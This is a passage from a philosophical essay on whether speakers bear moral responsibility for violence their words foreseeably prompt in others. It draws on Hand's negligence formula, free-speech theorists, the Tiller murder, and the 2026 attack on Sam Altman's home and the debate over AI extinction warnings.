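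If any twenty voices were enough, all thirty speakers have the same excuse, and nobody would be responsible for the three attacks they caused together. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Christopher Kutz reached a similar conclusion about the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. He held the crews accountable because they had knowingly joined in a common project.

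Kutz's reasoning applies to presenters at the same station who agree to hound a doctor, but not to thirty strangers who happen to dislike the same minority. Parfit's can apply to the strangers if they know, or ought to know, what they are adding to. A regular broadcaster usually meets that condition, but someone who posts a single insult may have no idea that twenty-nine others are doing the same.

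The excuse also looks weaker from the point of view of a speaker deciding whether to speak. He does not know how many voices it takes to tip a listener over, so his might be the one that does it. If the thirty contribute equally on average, each adds a tenth of an attack a year. This is just the 1 in 130 multiplied by 13 attacks, but it no longer seems negligible. A man who fired a rifle into a wood every year, with one chance in ten of hitting a walker, would be reckless. He could not excuse himself on the grounds that twenty-nine other people were shooting too, or that the police could not match the bullet.

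Sharing the harm with others therefore does not reduce a speaker's fault for adding to the danger. It does weaken the speaker's connection to any one victim, whose family cannot say which of the thirty speakers, if any, prompted the attack. An average also hides how much the speakers differ. One may have called the minority vermin, while another accurately reported that one of its leaders had stolen from a charity. Even if both added equally to the danger, only the first did so without a good reason.

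## Is speech exempt from the ordinary duty to guard against foreseeable misuse?

If a woman lends her car to a friend she knows to be drunk, and he runs over a cyclist, most people blame her as well as him. She did not want anybody hurt, but she could easily have foreseen the danger and kept the keys. A speaker can often see just as clearly that somebody may misuse his words. The speech exemption is the claim that speakers, unlike others who create risks, need not answer for harms that listeners choose to commit. It matters most for speakers who do not want violence, since hardly anyone would extend it to a man who asks his friends to beat up a witness.

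### The ordinary rule

The American judge Learned Hand gave the rule for ordinary risks its best-known form in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). After a tug's crew readjusted the ropes on a group of barges in New York harbour, one barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore the day before, and Hand held that her owner must bear part of the loss. Under Hand's formula, a person must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If a $50 watchman would remove a 1% chance of losing a $10,000 barge, the owner should hire him, because the expected loss is $100.

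A person can be liable for carelessness even when the harm depends on somebody else's crime. In 1970 a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable after someone assaulted and robbed a tenant, Sarah Kline, in the hallway of her building. The landlord knew about earlier crimes there and had let the building's security lapse. Similarly, the doctrine of negligent entrustment covers anyone who hands a dangerous thing to a person he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it. Someone who lends a car to such a person can't plead that the driver made his own choice, because the likelihood of that choice is what made it careless to lend the car.

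Speech is not the only exception in American law to the duty to guard against foreseeable misuse. Most states do not hold a private host liable when an adult guest gets drunk and kills somebody on the way home. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which shields gun makers and sellers from many lawsuits over the criminal misuse of their products. Supporters argued that such suits could bankrupt a lawful industry. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on the act to reject Mexico's claim against American gun makers whose weapons reach drug cartels. But the act preserves claims for negligent entrustment, so a victim can still sue a dealer who supplied a gun to someone he had reason to think would hurt people with it.

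An exemption for speakers would therefore not be unique, but it would need its own justification. It might also have similar limits, covering a speaker who addresses the public but not one who knows that a particular listener is about to attack someone.

### Why harmless speech needs no exemption

In *Must Speech Be Special?* (1983), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that the principle of free speech protects speech despite the harm it causes. If speech did no harm, a general respect for liberty would be enough to protect it. Famous American disputes over free speech nearly always involve some harm, such as the anguish that neo-Nazis caused by planning a march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived. For Schauer, then, a defender of special treatment for speech has to explain why people should put up with harm from speech that they would not accept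 from other conduct.

Schauer showed the flaw in a popular argument for protecting speech, that it lets people develop and express themselves. The conservative jurist Robert Bork had objected that people can also develop themselves by trading shares, working as a barmaid or rigging prices. Schauer added that anyone who relies on a principle must accept everything that follows from it or give a reason for drawing a line. If self-expression excuses a speaker who endangers others, it also excuses a motorist who expresses himself by driving at 120 miles an hour.

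Schauer argued that the First Amendment's mention of speech and not driving doesn't by itself justify treating them differently, because the amendment's words are too vague for judges to apply without a theory of their purpose. The text also doesn't settle what a speaker morally owes other people. Schauer suspected that a principle of free speech makes sense only if speech is special, and that speech probably isn't.

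Schauer did not think every justification for free speech was equally weak. People who defend free speech as part of democracy are at least consistent, because they protect voting just as strongly. He was also sympathetic to the idea that the First Amendment contains several separate principles, perhaps one for criticism of the government, one for scientific inquiry and one for art. On that view, a good reason to protect a critic of the government may not excuse someone who publishes a private citizen's address.

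### Mill and the time to reply

John Stuart Mill's argument relies on a real difference between speech and most risky conduct. Other people can answer speech, but they cannot make a drunk driver sober by arguing with him. Mill thought the state might generally restrict conduct that harms others, but Howard reads him as making a partial exception for speech that leaves a good deal of harmful speech alone. If an editor writes that corn dealers starve the poor, somebody can show that he is wrong before any reader acts. There is no time for that when someone says the same thing to an angry mob outside a dealer's house.

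In a footnote to *On Liberty*, Mill considered a harder case, the doctrine that it is right to kill a tyrant. He wanted complete freedom to argue for it, but thought the authorities might punish someone for instigating a particular killing, though only if "an overt act has followed" and was at least probably connected to the instigation. He would punish the orator, by contrast, whether or not the mob attacked. Cejudo (2020), in *J. S. Mill on Artistic Freedom and Censorship*, notes that officials can check for an overt act only afterwards, whereas they can see a mob outside a house in advance. On Cejudo's reading, Mill did not require an instigator to intend harm, because reckless speakers are also responsible. Mill therefore protected most speakers from punishment without exempting them all from a duty of care.

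His reason depends on listeners hearing replies. Someone will usually answer an accusation in a national newspaper, and most readers will see the answer. A man who spends his evenings in an online forum where everybody agrees may have a year to think and never hear the other side. The gunman who killed ten people in Buffalo in 2022 had plenty of time to think, and he used it to plan the attack. A speaker who knows that his audience hears nobody else cannot count on others to correct him.

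More speech also cannot counter some kinds of speech. If a newspaper prints a corn dealer's home address, a rival paper can defend the dealer's character but cannot make readers forget where he lives. Mill was defending the discussion of opinions, which does not include publishing an address.

### Scanlon's Millian Principle

In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), Thomas Scanlon looked for a protection for speech that would not depend on how well replies work. His Millian Principle limits the reasons the state may give for legally restricting speech, rather than listing kinds of speech it must leave alone. Under the principle, the state may not cite two kinds of harm as reasons. One is the harm people suffer simply by coming to hold false beliefs. The other is the harm listeners do when the words contributed only by leading them to think the acts worth doing, or by strengthening that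 belief.

Scanlon based the principle on a view of the state's authority. He held that this authority is legitimate only if citizens could recognise it while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such citizens decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh competing reasons. They can allow the state to forbid murder, but not to keep an argument for murder from them on the grounds that it might convince them.

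The principle still lets the state punish a threat, a libel, a false cry of "fire" in a crowded theatre, a shout that sets off an avalanche, or an order or signal given as part of a criminal plan. Scanlon would even let the state restrict a recipe for home-made nerve gas, because the recipe supplies a means of killing people and does not argue that anyone should. A home address seems similar to the recipe. But the line between reasons and means is hard to draw. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, give the example of somebody who tells a robber that a certain bank has lax security. The information helps her rob the bank, but it also gives her a reason to choose that bank.

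Words that only give reasons receive very strong protection, which extends to some speakers who hardly deserve it. In Blomberg's hypothetical case, Stringer tells Omar a truth that he expects will lead Omar to kill Mouzone, and it does, by making the killing seem worthwhile. Read literally, the Millian Principle forbids the state to cite the death as a reason for punishing Stringer's speech. Anyone who thinks Stringer is as guilty as a gunman will find that hard to accept, even if there are practical reasons to be cautious about prosecuting him.

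Scanlon came to doubt the theory. In *Freedom of expression and categories of expression* (1979), he observed that the principle seemed to prohibit laws against deceptive advertising and bans on televised cigarette advertisements. He also asked why people should bear "unlimited costs" for the sake of expression merely because the costs are of the two kinds he had ruled out. By 2011 he called the early account "mistaken in important respects". In his later work, he derives a right to free expression by weighing the interests of speakers, listeners and bystanders, including a bystander's interest in not being attacked.

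The American philosopher Susan Brison raised a related objection in "The Autonomy Defense of Free Speech" (1998). She asked why respect for autonomy should rule out interfering with speech when it doesn't rule out interfering with anything else. Deciding whether to drive home after a party is also an exercise of autonomy, but we don't think the police insult a drunk person by taking his keys. Brison also argued that hate speech can damage the autonomy of the people it attacks. A doctor who stops going out alone because of what a broadcaster says about her has lost some control over her life, so an appeal to autonomy doesn't automatically favour the broadcaster.

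The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, tries to defend part of Scanlon's 1972 theory. He drops its ambitious account of legitimate authority and keeps the idea that making up one's own mind has a special value. He also applies the idea more widely, to social norms and the rules of institutions such as universities. That brings it closer to a moral exemption for speakers, because it counts against social norms that shame people for arguing in favour of something dangerous.

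He admits that without Scanlon's theory of authority, it is difficult to treat the value of making up one's own mind as more than one consideration among many. He still resists case-by-case balancing, partly because of what he calls philosophical temperament and partly because he does not trust the people who would do it. His distrust is a sensible reason to keep such decisions away from officials, but a much weaker reason for an author not to weigh her own words against a stranger's safety, since she is not using power over anyone else's speech.

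### Strauss and persuasion

The American legal scholar David Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, defended a similar rule, which he called the persuasion principle. Under this principle, the government may not suppress an argument merely because it might convince listeners to act in a way that officials consider harmful. Strauss compared such suppression to lying, because a government that hides an argument from its citizens controls what they do by controlling what they get to think about.

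The comparison also limits the principle. A speaker who lies is manipulating his listeners himself, so he cannot appeal to their autonomy when the state stops him. The same is true of a speaker who tries to provoke them into acting before they have had time to think. The principle would not protect a broadcaster who knowingly invents an atrocity to turn his listeners against a minority, but it would protect a sincere essay whose reasoning convinces a reader that he ought to kill. Strauss accepted, however, that the government may override the principle if the consequences are severe enough.

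Strauss also conceded that the principle covers only wrongs done by the government. Officials wrong the essay's readers if they suppress it, but if they leave it alone and a reader kills somebody as a result, the killer has done wrong and they have not. That is a reasonable view of the state's special responsibility for its own acts. The author's position is different, because the essay is her own act and the death is one of its effects.

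Taking precautions against misuse need not insult an author's readers. Banks lock their vaults and pharmacists keep some drugs behind the counter without judging any particular customer, and few customers feel accused. A journalist who leaves out an address because one reader in a million might misuse it may seem to treat the other 999,999 as suspects, but she isn't judging any particular reader either. It would be more insulting to keep an argument from readers for fear that it would convince them, which is the case that worries Scanlon and Strauss.

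### Kramer's test

When Matthew Kramer demands wrongdoing that does not depend on communication, he means a kind of wrong that people can also commit without communicating. The meaning of the words can still matter. His example is somebody who maliciously shouts "fire" in a dark and crowded theatre. The shout does harm only because people understand it, but it belongs to a wider class of wrongs, the starting of dangerous public disturbances, which a person can also do by releasing a choking gas. The orator who goads a mob into killing a corn dealer is taking part in a lynching. Kramer counts his words among the first stages of the violence because they come so close to it and drive it so deliberately.

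Kramer argues that the test rules out the hate speech laws of Britain, Canada and most of western Europe. It also seems to protect an editor whose careless article leads to an assault a week later, because he is neither close to the violence nor driving it.

But much depends on how we describe the wrong. People can expose someone to a third person's violence without speaking. A prison guard does so if he locks an informer in a cell with the man he informed on. A broadcaster who reads out a doctor's address to an audience that has already attacked her clinic seems to commit the same kind of wrong. Kramer could answer that the orator is present and means to cause the violence, while the broadcaster is far away and may not want it. But the guard may not want it either, and the landlord in Washington was not in the hallway during the attack.

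A better answer is that "exposing people to other people's violence" covers too much. Almost any accusation exposes somebody to some risk, so a state that could punish all such exposure could punish nearly any criticism. That is a strong reason to keep the law narrow, but it does not morally justify the broadcaster's decision to read the address out.

### The heckler's veto

The heckler's veto gives a speaker a stronger reason to keep speaking than any of these arguments. The legal scholar Harry Kalven brought the term into common use in the 1960s, when southern officials stopped civil rights demonstrations on the grounds that hostile whites might riot. Applied mechanically, Hand's formula would support the officials, because the more violent a speaker's enemies are, the more likely harm is and the stronger the case for keeping quiet.

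The formula goes wrong here because it treats the probability as fixed. Hiring a watchman does not make a barge more likely to break loose. But if giving in to threats encourages more of them, as Wilson argues, a full calculation has to include the resulting attacks. Nobody can measure these precisely, but leaving them out assumes there will be none.

Something similar can happen when speakers merely have to pay for the risk. After large civil rights marches in Forsyth County, Georgia, in 1987, the county began charging up to $1,000 a day for a permit to demonstrate. It asked a white nationalist group for $100. The ordinary rule seems to support the county, since people whose activities are expensive to police might fairly bear some of the cost. But the fee could rise with the hostility an official expected, so opponents could make a demonstration more expensive by threatening to attack it.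 The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1992.

The heckler's veto justifies a narrower exemption than many speakers claim. It covers only violence by opponents who want the speaker to stop. The man who set out to shoot people at the Tides Foundation admired Glenn Beck and did not want to silence him, so asking Beck to be more careful would not have rewarded him. A speaker who guards against what his admirers might do gives them no power over what he may say. If anything, their violence harms his cause, and an admirer who understood this would have a reason to refrain.

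Speakers may owe precautions short of silence even when the violence would come from their opponents. Death threats over *The Satanic Verses* did not oblige Salman Rushdie's publishers to withdraw it. But they owed his translators a warning, and perhaps help with security, because the translators were running a risk partly for the publishers' benefit.

### A right to speak and a duty of care

In *On the Distinction Between Speech and Action*, Schauer (2015) observes that speech is supposed to lead to harm only through listeners' free decisions. Many writers infer that the state must respect those decisions by not restricting the speech. But on most accounts, people's freedom does not extend to harming others. Respect for autonomy therefore gives no more reason to tolerate speech likely to harm third parties than to tolerate other equally dangerous conduct. If speech deserves better treatment,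 Schauer thinks, the reason must lie in its consequences, and defenders of free speech would have to supply far more evidence about these than they have.

Schauer's colleague Leslie Kendrick thinks he asks too much. In *Use Your Words*, she argues that speech differs enough from other activities to support a right. According to Howard, she has also argued that a right to free speech may share its basis with other rights, and that it can exist without protecting harmful speech. Religious freedom, similarly, is still meaningful even though it does not cover harmful rituals.

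If Kendrick is right, a person can reject the speech exemption and still believe firmly in the right to free speech, just as a driver has a right to use the road but still has to watch for children. A careless driver usually endangers people to save a few minutes, though, while a speaker may be telling the public something it badly needs to know. The ordinary rule can account for this because it weighs the risk against the burden of avoiding it. Staying silent is often an enormous burden, since listeners lose everything they would have learned, but other precautions may be almost no burden.

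### An article with a million readers

Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that the head of a water company has let sewage into a river. The article gives his home address and calls him a parasite. A million people read it, and it raises each reader's chance of attacking him by one in 100 million. The expected number of extra attacks is 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.01. If the paper published a hundred such articles, it should expect about one extra attack.

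Comparing that risk with the burden of avoiding it requires a common scale. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If every attack were fatal, which overstates the danger, the expected harm from the article would be 0.01 × $13 million, or $130,000. That is 13 cents for each of a million readers. An article that helped to clean up a river would almost certainly be worth more than that to them, so the ordinary rule would not require the paper to withhold it.

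But silence is only one of the available precautions. The shares of risk in this table are invented for the sake of the example:

| Precaution | Share of the risk removed | Attacks avoided | Value | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not publishing | 100% | 0.01 | $130,000 | The whole article |
| Leaving out the home address | 50% | 0.005 | $65,000 | Almost nothing |
| Dropping the word "parasite" | 20% | 0.002 | $26,000 | Some of the article's anger |
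| Adding a sentence against violence | 5% | 0.0005 | $6,500 | A few seconds |

An editor can delete an address in a moment. If doing so prevents $65,000 of harm, the paper ought to do it, however valuable the rest of the article is. Hand's formula applies to each precaution separately, so the owner of a valuable barge still has to pay for a $50 watchman.

The cheap precautions also weaken the case for not publishing. If the editor takes all three and their effects are additive, the risk falls to a quarter of its original level and the expected harm to $32,500, or about three cents a reader. A speaker who is careful about the details therefore has a stronger claim to publish the substance.

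### Where the numbers are guesswork

Nobody knows whether the right figure is one in 100 million. Researchers could compare people whom newspapers had criticised with similar people whom they had not, but newspapers tend to criticise people who already have enemies. An article about a whole group is even harder to study, because attacks are as rare after one article as after one speech. If the article raised the expected number of attacks from 1 to 1.01, researchers would need about 40,000 such articles to distinguish the rise clearly from chance, even if they knew the original number exactly.

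The article's expected harm is $1.3 million if the true risk is ten times higher than assumed, and $13,000 if it is ten times lower. For an article of modest value, such as gossip about the water company's boss, that difference could decide whether the paper should publish at all, so an honest editor may have no firm answer. Removing the address is a much easier decision, because it takes a moment and would prevent $650 of expected harm even if the risk were a hundred times lower than assumed.

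The effect of a sentence condemning violence is also unclear. Readers who trust the author may take it seriously, but others may think lawyers made the paper add it, or even read it as covert approval. A condemnation that the author plainly means, and repeats when an admirer makes a threat, is probably more effective than a standard disclaimer, but no good evidence shows by how much. The true effect could be higher than the assumed 5 per cent, or it could be zero.

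### Who bears the risk

The same expected total of 0.01 attacks can be spread across many people or fall on one. If the article insults a minority of a million people, and the danger falls on them equally, each person's risk of attack rises by one in 100 million. The water company's boss bears all of the risk, so his chance of attack is one in a hundred. If every attack is fatal, that is roughly two hundred times the average American's chance of being murdered in a given year.

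Adding up harms and benefits treats these two cases alike. Many philosophers would not, because they doubt that small benefits to a great many people can justify a large risk to one. Scanlon's later approach compares the strongest objection any individual has on each side. The boss has a very strong objection to a one in a hundred chance of death, whereas no reader loses much if the paper leaves out his address. If the paper had to drop the whole story, people who swim in the river could also object, and some of them might have fallen ill. Both methods imply that the paper may publish the story but should omit the address, though the boss has a stronger claim to extra precautions than the total suggests.

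### The price of careful wording

Of the precautions in the table, defenders of free speech have most reason to dispute dropping the word "parasite", because the insult expresses what the author thinks of the man. None of the arguments for an exemption gives much support to publishing the address. The address persuades nobody of anything, no reply can undo its publication, and leaving it out gives no one the power to block the story.

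In 1968 Paul Cohen wore a jacket with an obscene slogan against the draft in a Los Angeles courthouse. He could have stated his opposition without the obscenity, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1971, reasoning in part that words carry emotion as well as ideas. For example, someone who has swum in sewage may feel that "the company broke its permit" leaves out the most important thing, that she is furious and has a right to be. The Court also reasoned that a government that may ban particular words can easily end up suppressing ideas.

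Demands for moderate language also tend to fall on people with grievances, since comfortable people have less to be angry about. Martin Luther King wrote his letter from jail to answer clergymen who had called the Birmingham demonstrations unwise and untimely. Requiring angry people to speak as calmly as company lawyers would give companies an advantage in most arguments.

These losses should be counted, and they can be large enough to justify keeping an insult. Their size depends on the words. "He poisoned our river and he doesn't care" expresses as much fury as "parasite" and also describes what the man did. "Parasite" suggests that he is something to get rid of, as did the word "cockroaches" when Rwandan broadcasters used it for people. An author who can express the same anger in other words loses very little by using them, and she ought to do so if she has reason to think that some of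 her readers are looking for a target.

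## What may people say when they believe others are doing grave harm?

An author who calls the head of a water company a parasite can usually make her point without the word. A nurse who believes that care home staff are abusing residents cannot leave out the accusation, because it is her point. The same is true of people who think that abortion kills children or that artificial intelligence may end the human race. Opponents often tell them that anyone who really believed this would support violence to stop it.

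People draw different conclusions from this argument. A few killers have used it to justify themselves. After an attack on an AI executive's home in April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* collected posts that used the argument to accuse peaceful critics of AI of cowardice or insincerity. Others concluded that the critics should stop warning people, in case someone who believed them turned violent.

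### From belief to violence

Suppose a woman walking past a pond sees a man holding a child under the water. She may knock him down, but the wrongness of drowning a child is only part of the reason. Several other things are true as well:

- Force is necessary. Shouting will not stop him, and the police cannot arrive in time.
- It will work. Once he is down, the child can breathe.
- It is proportionate. Hurting him is a much smaller evil than letting the child drown.
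- She has the authority to use it. In an emergency, any bystander may defend a victim.

Suppose a man becomes convinced that fumes from a factory will kill a thousand people over the next twenty years, and he shoots the manager. The harm he fears is far greater than one drowning. But the owners appoint another manager and the fumes continue, so even if he is right about the danger, the killing has saved no one. He never tried the courts or the newspapers, and his neighbours, some of whom read the evidence differently, had no say in what he did.

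The seriousness of a wrong therefore mainly affects whether force would be proportionate. Whether force is necessary, effective and authorised depends on other facts, and people who agree about the wrong can still disagree about those facts.

The argument has some force, though. A warning of mass death removes one of the usual reasons against violence, and a listener who has lost hope in the courts and overestimates what a gun can achieve may think no other reasons remain. Critics of the argument can't reply that private force against a lawful practice is always wrong. Most people now think that slaves could rightly fight their owners, although the law protected the owners, and Abba Kovner did nothing wrong by calling for resistance in the Vilna ghetto. Anyone who warns of grave harm but rejects violence has to explain why the other conditions for justified violence are not met in that case.

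### The killing of George Tiller

Opponents of abortion have faced this argument for decades. Many of them call abortion murder, and in the 1990s a small group concluded that violence was justified. Paul Hill, a former minister, publicly defended killing abortion doctors and then, in 1994, shot dead a doctor and his escort outside a Florida clinic.

George Tiller ran a clinic in Wichita, Kansas, and was one of the few American doctors who performed abortions late in pregnancy. An activist had shot him in both arms in 1993. On 31 May 2009 Scott Roeder killed him in the entrance hall of Tiller's church, where he was serving as an usher. The Fox News presenter Bill O'Reilly had discussed Tiller on more than two dozen programmes and often repeated the nickname "Tiller the baby killer".

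The main anti-abortion organisations condemned Tiller's murder. The journalist William Saletan replied in *Slate* that they could hardly mean both this condemnation and their claim that abortion was murder, because if abortion was murder, shooting Tiller was an efficient way to prevent murders.

At his trial Roeder said that he had acted to protect unborn children. The judge would not let the jury consider the lesser charge of voluntary manslaughter, reasoning that nobody was in imminent danger at the back of a church on a Sunday morning and that Tiller's work was lawful. An opponent of abortion will not find the point about lawfulness very persuasive, since he objects to the law itself. The point about danger is stronger, because it distinguishes Roeder from the woman at the pond, who had no time to try anything else.

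After the murder, Tiller's family closed the clinic, and no other opened in the building until 2013. Some women who would have gone there may not have found another doctor in time. Someone who rejects violence only because it never works therefore has a weak argument against Tiller's murder. The claim that violence was unnecessary has held up better. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that had protected abortion nationwide, and more than a dozen states then banned nearly all abortions. Lawful campaigning achieved far more than Roeder did, though nobody could be sure in 2009 that it would.

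The strongest ground for the organisations' position is that individuals lack the authority to kill on their own moral judgement. People disagree deeply about the moral status of a foetus, as they do about the status of animals and the justice of wars. If anyone who felt certain could kill on that basis, nobody would be safe, including campaigners against abortion. A person can believe that the law permits murder and still accept this reason for trying to change it peacefully. But the reason may seem weak to someone who thinks that hundreds of thousands of children die every year while the campaign goes on, which is why the argument keeps recurring.

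### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Some people think that AI companies will soon build systems far more capable than humans, and that nobody will be able to control them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the result they predict in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This view accuses the companies of endangering everyone's life, so the argument from belief to violence seems to apply fully.

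At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

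Officers found kerosene, a lighter and a document entitled "Your Last Warning". In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that the defendant admitted in the document to trying to kill Altman, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. He also wrote of "our impending extinction". If the allegations are true, his document is the clearest incitement in the affair, in the ordinary sense of the word.

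Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. California charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, for which he could face life in prison. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His lawyer called the attack a "property crime, at best". In June the police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). His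 lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack.

Moreno-Gama had posted on the forums of two campaign groups. PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems and rejects illegal protest. It said he had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes a December 2025 post linked to him: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI, a more confrontational group, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting.

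### Who blamed whom

Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that the "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear extinction, should look hard at "what they have helped incite" (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, quotes him calling the attack "the logical outcome" of the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, and quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, saying that the doomers' ideas "do have consequences".

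Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against what she calls AI panic, made the fullest case. After reading Discord posts by the accused man, she concluded that talk of extinction had shaped "a long radicalization process". She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose even if nobody calls for violence. She also saw an earlier incident as a warning to the campaigners. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported to police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at its offices.

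Altman instead suspected a long investigation into his honesty that *The New Yorker* had just published. He called it "incendiary" and wondered whether the attack showed "the power of words and narratives". The document's reported contents support Krishnan's explanation more than Altman's, since they concern extinction and not Altman's honesty.

The evidence that warnings of extinction influenced the attack is better than the evidence that Sarah Palin's map influenced Jared Loughner. The accused man repeated the warnings, and he allegedly chose a target that fits them. It is harder to know what he would have done without them. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows how much PauseAI's rhetoric affected him and how much he sought out the forum because of views he already held. A man suffering from psychosis might have fixed on some other danger, or the warnings might have been especially harmful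 to him.

Hostility to AI can also turn violent without fear of extinction. A few days before the attack, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills and noise.

Critics of Krishnan and Altman replied that AI executives had used the same language. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elon Musk spoke in 2014 of "summoning the demon". *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a technology journalist's column in Platformer, concludes that Altman's call for calm "does ring hollow".

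This reply exposes a double standard and makes it hard to argue that only a reckless person could warn of extinction, since the people building the technology have done so. It does not show that the language is safe, because both groups could be careless. Krishnan's side could answer that the executives usually add that careful companies can manage the danger, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone succeeds. A desperate listener may well react differently to those two messages.

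Wright holds that speakers are not morally responsible when their words inspire or provoke others to do things the speakers do not espouse and did not mean to encourage. But he thinks it healthy to discuss which kinds of speech make violence more likely, because conscientious people can then choose their words better. The first claim is too generous to reckless speakers, such as a comedian who repeats a routine that led last week's audience to beat up a traffic warden, even though he does not want it to happen again.

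Wright adds that if people want to speculate about causes, they should also consider the impression that rich men are blocking regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $50 million to a political group that opposes regulation. Wright presents this explanation of the attack as speculation, and it is no better supported than Krishnan's.

Krishnan's word "incite" does not fit what the campaigners did, either in ordinary language or under the Brandenburg test, because they did not call for any attack. The serious charge against them is carelessness, because Kirchner's alleged threats had shown that someone close to the movement might turn violent. It is fair to ask what precautions the campaigners took afterwards.

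### Yudkowsky's answer

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes lawful force from private violence. Lawful force, at its best, comes from a short list of known sources, and people can learn the rules and avoid it. Private violence is unpredictable, which Yudkowsky argues is why people feel more threatened by someone who calls for street violence than by someone who calls for a law. He wants an international treaty that would confine the specialised chips used for advanced AI to supervised data centres. In 2023 he wrote that governments must be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and he complains that opponents describe this as a call for bombing data centres.

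His critics think the distinction makes little difference. They are right that a writer who says the danger would justify an airstrike implies that it is worth killing people to prevent. But no reader can order an airstrike. Someone who proposes a treaty is asking for public argument, votes and negotiation, and other people can refuse at each stage.

Yudkowsky argues mainly that private violence could not prevent extinction even if every warning about AI were true. He compares this to a parent who is certain that a child has cancer, and writes that "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". If one AI company closed, he argues, its rivals would buy its chips, and if one researcher died, somebody else would make the next discovery a few months later. Closing a single coal power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death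 slightly, not save 5 per cent of humanity.

This makes ineffectiveness a much better argument against violence over AI than against Roeder's, since closing one clinic could prevent some abortions. The argument is weaker against someone who expects a treaty in a few years, because even a short delay would then be valuable. Yudkowsky replies that violent movements lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, so an attack would make a treaty less likely. The aftermath in April fits this, because officials and executives immediately used the attack against the people giving the warnings.

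He also appeals to statistics on nonviolent movements. The best known come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Most of those campaigns aimed to remove governments or occupying armies, so the figures are a less reliable guide to a campaign for a treaty.

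An opponent can still complain that this objection to murder is merely tactical, and one of the posts Mowshowitz collected makes that charge against Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz answers that violence would be wrong even if it worked, and that people dwell on its ineffectiveness because hardly anyone disputes that it is immoral. Both the moral and the practical objections seem worth making. Someone who thinks the end of the world suspends ordinary morality may listen only to the practical one, but someone who has heard only that one may convince himself that his own plan would work.

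### Duties for people who give warnings

Both sides would probably accept that a warning should be accurate, but they disagree about what accuracy requires. Under the ordinary duty of precaution, speakers weigh the risk of speaking against the value of what they have to say, so those who predict a bigger disaster seem to get more latitude. A one in a million chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any danger to one executive. By that reasoning, someone with no good evidence could excuse any dangerous speech by predicting the end of the world, so a speaker needs good evidence as well as high stakes.

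Mowshowitz thinks people may say "if X, then Y" when they consider the link very likely, for example above 90 per cent, and should otherwise state their own probability. That is a good test of candour, but a person can be 95 per cent sure on poor grounds. Weiss-Blatt objects that prominent campaigners keep insisting that extinction is imminent. Her objection is stronger against their confidence and how soon they expect extinction than against the claim that AI poses a serious risk, which AI companies' own leaders have endorsed.

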